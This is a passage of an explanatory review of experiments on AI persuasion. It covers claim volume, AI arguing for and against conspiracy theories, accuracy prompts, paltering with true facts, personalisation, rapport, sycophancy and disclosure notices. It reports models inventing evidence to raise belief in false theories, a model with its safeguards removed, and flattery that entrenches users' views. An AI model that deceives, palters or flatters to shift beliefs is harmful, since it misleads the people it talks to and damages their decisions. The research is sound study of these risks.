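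The slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed-down one. Targets were randomly assigned to one of the two versions, so this is strong evidence that the restrictions made the AI less persuasive. The restrictions did not make targets give up sooner, since conversations with the two versions had almost the same number of turns.

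The restrictions also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Consistent with this, targets' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell more (about 12 points each on a 100-point scale) than their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation (six or seven points).

### Why claim counts don't settle the cause

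Across 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, some with AI and some with people, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (linear fit, R² = 0.89). The relationship was just as close among human persuaders alone and among AI persuaders alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, persuasiveness did not differ significantly between people and AI.

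The line uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain. The two versions of the AI give a rough idea of the size. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings:

4.2 points ÷ 1.6 doublings ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

At that rate, going from 5 claims to 10 would gain as much as going from 20 to 40. The coaching result fits too, since making 54% more claims should have gained the debaters about 1.6 points, well within the margin of error around the 1.0 they actually gained.

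But a close correlation across 13 averages doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion, because the groups differed in many other ways. For example, debaters made more claims than random laypeople, but they also had more training, preparation and money at stake. Averages also tend to correlate more strongly than individual cases, so claim counts would predict the result of any single conversation much less well.

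The experiment that slowed the AI down provides better evidence, but it made the AI's replies shorter, slower and less full of claims at the same time, so it shows that throughput matters but not which part of it. When the researchers considered both the number of claims and the word count, claims predicted persuasiveness better, which is some reason to think that length alone does not explain the effect. The levers study also randomly assigned a prompt telling the AI to use facts, and this increased both the number of claims and persuasion, but such a prompt could also change the tone of a reply or the kind of argument it contains.

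One comparison fits poorly with the explanation that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims. The coached debaters made 1.6 extra claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made 12, yet it was no more persuasive than they were. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, the AI should have been ahead by more than three points. The debaters must have had some other strength, such as better-chosen arguments or a more natural manner. Similarly, when the researchers included the slowed-down AI in their analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

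A cleaner test would compare two AIs that write equally long replies at the same speed, one making many factual claims and the other using the space for examples, opinions and questions. If both were equally persuasive, the number of claims would not explain AI's advantage over skilled people.

### Three ways more claims could persuade

If claims do cause the effect, they could do so in three ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between them. Suppose Maya gives Tom 12 facts about the flood-relief charity. Each one might move him a little. Or 11 might have no effect, while the other, that he can cancel whenever he likes, answers his real worry. Or he might not weigh any of them, and assume that a charity with so much in its favour must be a good one.

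If only one argument matters to each person, extra claims should help less and less, because the persuader will often have made that argument already. The logarithmic pattern fits this explanation. But personalisation should then also be powerful, because a persuader who knew Tom's worry could address it immediately. In the levers study, personalisation added less than half a point, which counts against the explanation, although the models may have been bad at guessing which argument each person needed.

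If people use the number of claims as a shortcut for judging an argument, weak or irrelevant claims should work nearly as well as good ones, at least for people who aren't thinking hard. Opinions formed this way should also fade quickly. But the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, so there is no sign that it depended more on the shortcut than theirs did.

The explanations have different implications for the person being persuaded. Someone who changes their mind because an AI found the fact they were missing may be better off, provided the fact is true, while someone who is merely impressed by a long list has learned much less. More than one explanation could be right, even within a single conversation.

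### Whether AI wins by sounding certain

Liu and colleagues explained the AI's advantage in their quiz differently. They counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and found that Claude used them more often than people did. Persuaders who used more of them also tended to be more successful, so Claude may have won partly by expressing more conviction.

Their own figures are compatible with a large effect of text length, though. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote only 14. An analysis of several writing features together attributed about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead to maximizers and 4.8 points to word count, but the word-count estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. DeepSeek v3 also counts against the conviction explanation, because it used maximizers even more often than Claude but was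 less persuasive.

The contest study is stronger evidence against the idea that AI wins by sounding certain. The AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders did, and fewer hedges such as "maybe". It still won easily, and adjusting for all these words did not reduce its lead. Sounding certain may have helped Claude in a quiz, where people wanted a quick answer from someone who seemed to know, but it does not explain why AI beats skilled people in longer conversations about policy.

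### Speech, friends and unpaid conversations

All of these contests took place in text, where AI's speed is most useful. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply would take around two minutes to say aloud. People also talk much faster than they type, so in speech an AI would probably lose much of its advantage in how much it can say in a given time. Face-to-face persuaders can build rapport and use their standing, though research on video messages suggests that seeing the speaker adds only a little to political persuasion.

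The contest study's software may have slowed people down more than real chat apps do. It blocked copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send more information than the debaters did, though it's unclear how much of the gap with AI that would close.

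The persuaders and targets were also strangers. People may give more weight to a few words from a friend or their own doctor than to 37 claims from a stranger, but none of these experiments tested that. The contest study also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better than debaters and canvassers.

Finally, the targets were paid volunteers, and many had several conversations. The AI's lead was similar in their first session, and it was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. But everyone in those subgroups had agreed to spend time discussing politics or charity with a stranger. An advantage that depends on long, detailed replies will be smaller if people stop reading them, and people who aren't being paid have less reason to continue.

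## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

Even if AI persuades people by giving them a lot of information, the information might not have to be true. In the levers study, the more persuasive versions of the AI tended to be less accurate, but that doesn't show that their false claims changed anyone's mind. Experiments in which an AI argues for something false provide better evidence.

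Models that are free to make things up can talk people into a conspiracy theory about as easily as out of one. Telling a model to use only accurate claims makes it much worse at promoting a conspiracy theory but barely affects its ability to debunk one.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

This research began with people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that these people had rarely heard a good answer to their own evidence. Psychologists had often explained such beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a desire for certainty or control. If so, facts would do little to change them. The procedure resembled that of the later study of the attacks on Trump and Kirk. Participants described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it, and rated their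 confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4 Turbo. The model received each person's evidence and first rating, then argued against the theory for three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average.

A control group talked to the model about pets, firefighters or American healthcare. Compared with this group, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months, belief had not significantly recovered.

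These figures come from the original analysis, which contained mistakes. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The conversations still reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect still lasted two months.

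Other researchers have had similar results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) also found that chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs about health (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

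*Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people to find out which part of it mattered. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers told participants that it aimed to change their minds, when its answers were short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Only removing the counterevidence eliminated the average effect, although a few people, such as the moon-landing sceptic, changed their minds without it. A meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, reported by PsyPost, similarly suggests that challenging a theory's specific dates and numbers works better than encouraging general scepticism.

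The AI's persuasiveness evidently depended on evidence, but these studies can't show whether the evidence had to be true, because nearly all of it was. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims in the 2024 study and rated 127 true and one misleading. One small hint that truth mattered is that the AI did not significantly reduce belief among the roughly 1.2% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. But this was only a couple of dozen people, and the model may not have argued very hard against something it had learned was true.

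### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those whose confidence in it was between 25 and 75 took part, so that their belief had room to move either way. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

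The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but with instructions to argue using only accurate claims. The fourth used four newer models, among the most advanced at the time. The instructions in every experiment except the third explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
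|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories as when debunking them. Among the newer models, Gemini was better at debunking, while Claude and Grok were somewhat better at promoting. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. The experiments had no control group, so the figures include any change in people's answers that would have happened anyway, but control groups in earlier studies barely changed their answers.

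One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o gave the participant a series of invented facts supporting this claim, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

People did not seem to hold the falsehoods against the AI. In the first experiment, participants gave the arguments of the AI promoting the theory 4.1 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.8 for the debunking AI. They also said it told them more that was new and seemed less adversarial, and they rated the two as similarly unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking, a small difference that was not quite significant in the second experiment. One likely reason for the better ratings is that participants half believed the theory already, so the debunking AI had to contradict them. (One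 sentence in the paper, about all four experiments combined, has the debunking AI ahead on these ratings. It conflicts with the abstract and the separate results, and may be a labelling error.)

### Where the truth did better

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI promoting a theory more often persuaded people that there might be some truth in it, while the debunking AI persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

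Part of this difference may come from the scale. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by that much. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall.

Debunking also changed what people were willing to tell others more than promotion did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the proportion who would post in support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither of which was quite significant, and did not change significantly with Gemini.

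Private belief had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so people must have been more cautious about repeating the conspiracy theory than about believing it. Costello and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sharing false stories harms people's reputations. Participants may also have wanted to look sensible to the researchers, although they would presumably want to look sensible to real readers too. This caution could slow the spread of a false belief, but it doesn't protect the person who holds it. Someone whom an AI has persuaded that a vaccine is a plot may tell nobody and still refuse the vaccine.

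### Correcting the false claims

For ethical reasons, the researchers gave a correction to everyone who had talked to an AI promoting a conspiracy theory. They first warned these participants that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then read the whole conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and rebutted each false claim.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than when they started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aeroplanes ended at 10%. People probably finished below their starting level because the correction was itself a debunking conversation and came after they learned that the other side had lied to them.

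In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also received the correction, and their belief stayed low. So the correction didn't simply undo the first AI's effect.

These corrections came under favorable conditions, because the AI delivered them immediately and knew exactly what the participant had heard. Outside a study, a deceptive persuader won't arrange a correction, and perhaps no one else will know what was said in a private conversation. The experiments don't show whether a correction would work as well weeks later, after the person had repeated the claims to friends or found other people who believed them.

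### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, GPT-4o still had to try to persuade, but its prompt required it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments." Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed.

This happened in two ways. The model sometimes stopped arguing for the theory at all. Standard GPT-4o had tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, but under the new instruction it did so in only 85%. In many of the others it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive, keeping only 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Together, these figures come close to the measured result:

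0.85 × 7.6 + 0.15 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.3 points

The instruction removed about seven points. By this rough calculation, about four were due to weaker arguments and about three to the model's failure to argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to the model's failure to comply, but by their own figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. The two causes are hard to separate because the model probably failed to comply most often when the theory had the least support.

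The arguments became weaker because the AI had been relying on invented evidence. The instruction to be honest reduced the share of its claims that were false from 22.8% to 5.9% when it promoted a theory, but only from 4.5% to 4.0% when it debunked one. Most of the theories were false, so the debunking AI had plenty of true facts to use and lost almost nothing by having to be honest. If an AI were arguing against something true, the same instruction should make it less persuasive.

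The second and third experiments are not perfectly comparable. The researchers recruited the participants separately, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average. The new prompt also withdrew the permission to invent evidence, so it changed two things at once. But participants within the third experiment were randomly assigned, so it still clearly shows that the AI was better at debunking than promoting when it had to be accurate.

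Someone who wants to mislead people won't tell an AI to be honest, so the protection would have to come from its developer. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. It had the same permission to lie as the other newer models, but promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to, while Claude, Grok and Gemini did so in 88% to 97%. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations and refused in 15.6%, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. But safeguards can be removed, as they were from GPT-4o in the first experiment, and nobody tried this with GPT-5.2.

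### Misleading people with true facts

A model told to be accurate can still mislead people, because true claims can together suggest a false conclusion. Suppose Maya tells Tom that a flood-relief charity repaired 40 houses last year and that three of their cousins signed up to support it. Both claims are true, but she leaves out that most of the charity's income went on fundraising and that two of the cousins have since cancelled. Tom could check both claims and still have the wrong impression of the charity.

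Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering". *JANUS* (2026), which studies how a language model's goals can distort its presentation of facts, draws on earlier research into several ways of doing this. A persuader can choose which facts to mention, emphasise some over others, order them to favour a conclusion, or state a number more precisely than the evidence supports.

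The conspiracy experiments suggest that AI models can effectively mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o increased belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as its overall effect. When instructed to be accurate, it increased belief by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter. The most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence, so the comparison doesn't prove that false claims add nothing. Claude's results also suggest that a model can persuade without making mostly false claims. Claude raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

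A true fact can mislead because of what people infer from it. The CIA did run secret experiments on people without their consent, and the trails behind aeroplanes can linger for hours. If an AI cites both facts to argue that aeroplanes are secretly spraying chemicals, the listener may think the theory more likely, even though neither fact is evidence of spraying. Checking each claim separately would not catch the problem. A fact-checker would have to ask what the AI had left out and whether its conclusion followed.

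Ordinary training may unintentionally make paltering more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied an AI assistant in a marketplace task before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for replies people prefer. Afterward, paltering's estimated harm to users' decisions nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, overtaking that of unverified claims. These estimates come from a statistical model of which tactics were associated with worse decisions, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the tactics directly.

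### Whether people reject bad arguments

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are less gullible than commonly assumed, partly because they can tell strong arguments from weak ones. This would seem to give true claims an advantage, since they usually have more and better evidence behind them.

The evidence supports Mercier's claim about arguments, but it doesn't show that people can spot false evidence. The debunking AI had no average effect without counterevidence, so participants did respond to reasons. In the earlier experiments on distraction, people who paid attention responded less to weak arguments. But an argument can look strong because its evidence is invented, as Maya's story about the family was. If an AI makes up a laboratory report of strange chemicals in the rain, a careful reader may find it more convincing than a careless reader would.

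Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether false claims persuade as well as true ones, using questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability and general knowledge. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions each with GPT-4.5. The last was a question the student had felt very unsure about, and the AI always argued against the student's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The AI persuaded the student 82% of the time when its own answer was false and 76% when it was true, but the difference was not significant.

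Students were much more confident about the question they discussed first. When the AI disagreed with them about it, it persuaded them 81% of the time with a true answer and 61% with a false one. This difference was not quite significant either, but across four experiments Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident. Confident people who are wrong may discover that their reasons don't hold up, and those who are right may have good reasons to fall back on, which people with no firm view lack.

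Learning the right answers afterwards helped participants far more than judging the arguments did. Participants who received this feedback followed an AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of noticing which AI was misleading them. People rarely get such prompt feedback on claims about politics or history.

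The conspiracy experiments also studied people without a firm view, so they don't show that an AI can convert a convinced sceptic. There is evidence that debunking works on committed believers. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 US election among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims, with the largest reductions among those who believed most strongly. No comparable experiment has tried to convince people of a conspiracy theory they firmly reject.

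Across the four conspiracy experiments, unsure people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether they heard the case for a theory or against it, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference. The effect also varied by topic. The gap in belief change between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 38.7 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, but 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51. All the participants were paid American volunteers, with an average age between 46 and 59 depending on the experiment.

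Other beliefs may be harder to change with any information, true or false. The researcher Oktar told Nautilus magazine that facts are unlikely to have a large effect on beliefs that tie people to their family, religion or political group, because people have something personal to lose by giving them up. Most conspiracy theories concern distant events that people can't investigate themselves, whereas Tom can ring his mother and ask whether she really cried. It would probably be harder for an AI to mislead people about something they can check with a phone call, but none of these experiments tested that.

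## What rapport, personal information and the partner's identity contribute

When Maya asks Tom for £20 a month, some of her advantages have nothing to do with the charity. She knows he is short of money and that a flood once ruined his flat. He likes her, and he knows he is talking to his sister rather than a stranger or a piece of software.

An AI can imitate some of this by collecting personal details and being friendly. In experiments so far, neither has reliably made AI more persuasive. Telling people they are talking to an AI hasn't reliably made it less persuasive, but telling them what the AI is trying to do has.

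### What "64%" and "81%" mean

The best-known evidence that personal details help an AI persuade people comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Software randomly assigned each person a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents also received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

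The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |
| GPT-4 without it | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
| Human with personal information | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |

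Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people end up on their opponent's side after debating a human, the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a 44% chance. In this made-up case, "81% higher odds" means 14 more people in every hundred.

News reports more often give the figure of 64.4%, which is the same result in another form:

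1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

When people who debated the informed GPT-4 were compared with people who debated a human, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Ties are likely on a five-point scale. If 40 of every 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39 and the human 21. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* doesn't mention that ties were excluded and reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64% of the time". The figure is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. A simpler analysis put GPT-4's advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

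Some of that advantage came from how poorly the other opponents did. In every other condition, people tended to move slightly away from their opponent's side, perhaps because they had spent ten minutes defending their own.

These figures all compare GPT-4 with humans, so they don't show whether the personal information helped. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. The original article described that difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal information, but the confidence interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the information may have helped a great deal or not at all.

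The debates were also unusual because GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It wrote less than its opponents, so it couldn't win by supplying more text. Choosing the right point for a particular person may matter more when there is room for only one point.

### Other tests of personalisation

Larger studies, including the levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues and the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, have found little benefit from personalisation, and it can make a message less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated them. For some participants, it explained the same arguments with analogies from their job, studies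 or hobbies. When its tone was neutral, these analogies made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. They also made its answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. Being told that an explanation was "based on your background" may also have made people suspicious.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of written appeals for donations, reports that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments. Correctly tailored messages raised more money in only one of the two.

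The most favourable results for personalization come from matching messages to personality and values. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological traits influenced their attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. These were single messages, but in a conversation a chatbot can learn what matters to someone as they talk, which may be why giving it information about the person beforehand adds so little.

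### What a long-term assistant knows

Six demographic facts give much less information about a person than an assistant could learn in a year of daily use. Maya would have trouble persuading Tom if she knew only his age and how he votes. Some models in the levers study received a person's opinion on a policy and their reasons for it, but even that is much less than a history of their worries, habits and past decisions.

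The closest test of a long-term assistant is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information.

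People felt closer to the AI as the days passed, but giving it personal information about them did not increase that closeness. After the first session, they were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version than from the non-personalised one, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalise its replies are a more likely cause than any information it had stored. The gap narrowed over the week.

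On the last day, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Personalisation didn't make them accept more of the impossible suggestions. Those who had used the version with a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 SD), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance. The rate at which they revealed personal information also seemed to rise faster, so an assistant with a memory may gradually learn more about its users than one without.

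These assistants gave advice over only five days and weren't pursuing a goal of their own. No one has yet tested whether months of personal history would help an AI that is trying to persuade someone.

### Rapport

Rapport is the ease, warmth and mutual attention that develop when a conversation goes well. A persuader can try to build it by being friendly, listening carefully or paying compliments. Salespeople and campaigners have long assumed that rapport makes people easier to persuade.

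In the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, attentive listening increased trust but not persuasion, and warmth has not increased persuasion either. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave some participants an assistant that praised their questions and used emojis. Without the tailored analogies, this warmth also made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. An assistant with both warmth and tailored analogies was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. Style made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the AI.

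*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar split in recent studies of charity chatbots. Changing the chatbots' emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted them and how empathetic they seemed, but did not consistently affect donations.

Rapport may take longer to have an effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

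Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but the advantage fell from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Attachment followed a different pattern. People who used these versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. Reliance, the closest measure to persuasion, included acting on the AI's advice and rose by only 2.7 points. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, so the topic affected it more than the AI's manner did. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, not in the most intense version.

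Trust could also come from experience, as it does with a doctor who has been right before. Jones and colleagues found that a partner with a record of helpful answers was not significantly more persuasive than one in a first conversation. An AI with a mixed record was less persuasive than one with a good record. People seem to trust an AI from the start, so a bad record reduces its persuasiveness more than a good record increases it.

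### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. An AI can be sycophantic while arguing against someone, for example by praising their insight before disagreeing or by softening every objection.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied this in spoken conversation. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate how far feminism had gone, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or to take no particular position.

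Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the opposite side. The AI with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

A second model, which the researchers had checked against human coders, found social sycophancy in 87% to 98% of the conversations, depending on the condition. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change (the estimated difference was −0.05 points). But people in sycophantic conversations felt more positive, thought the AI agreed with them more, and rated it as more persuasive.

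This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy and the researchers did not assign it at random. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.54 to 0.44 points, so the study could have missed an effect of sycophancy as large as that of the AI arguing for "too far". The study also covered only one topic and one model.

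Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, varied flattery at random. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, some talked to an ordinary AI, some to a more sycophantic one, and some to none.

The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the AI to drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the AI's information and allowed for its flattery. A more sycophantic AI brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no conversation did. There was no sign that praise made opposing arguments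 easier to accept.

Flattery has a clearer effect on people's opinions of themselves. In experiments on personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic AI with a non-sycophantic one. People who talked to the sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Both groups talked to an AI, so some of this difference may come from the non-sycophantic one challenging people.

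These results are compatible. Telling people they are right can strengthen a view they would like to hold, but it does little to move them to a different one. Maya won't get a donation by telling Tom he is right to keep his money. Someone who wants Tom to stay angry with Maya could have much more success by telling him his anger is justified.

### Whether it matters that the partner is an AI

People may trust an argument more, rather than less, when they think an AI wrote it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants read a message against their own view on a policy. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers attributed it to an AI for some and to a person for others. Participants who thought an AI had written the message were more open to it, and more willing to share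 it and look for further information. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

People can be open to an argument without accepting it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) measured changes in opinion. AI-written messages moved support for policies by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95% of people who saw an "AI" label believed it, yet they moved only about one point less than people who saw a "human" label, and the difference was not significant.

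Evidence from conversations is mixed on whether a partner is more persuasive when people believe it is human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they took it for a human. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, Ballot and colleagues found that their 554 participants gave up more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought they were talking to a person. Tomaino and Jung found that seeming human made a partner less persuasive in conversations about matters such as when to exercise.

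The topic of conversation may explain the disagreement. An AI's apparent neutrality is useful in politics, where people expect human opponents to be biased. It may matter less in health, where some people would rather trust a person. The label doesn't have a consistent effect that a regulator could rely on.

### Disclosure as a protection

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, tested whether this kind of notice protects people from persuasion. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 UK adults were given different notices and talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy.

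| Notice | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The simple label made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Revealing the aim and instructions roughly halved the effect. People who saw this notice reported arguing back more and finding the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave sooner.

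However, the notice was unusually damning. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, and the experiment can't show which part of the notice made people wary. A bland statement that "this assistant supports the policy" might have a much smaller effect.

Warnings about flattery have been less successful. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it, but did not significantly reduce their belief that they were right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. The title slightly overstates the result, since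 the data leave room for a small reduction in people's belief that they were right.

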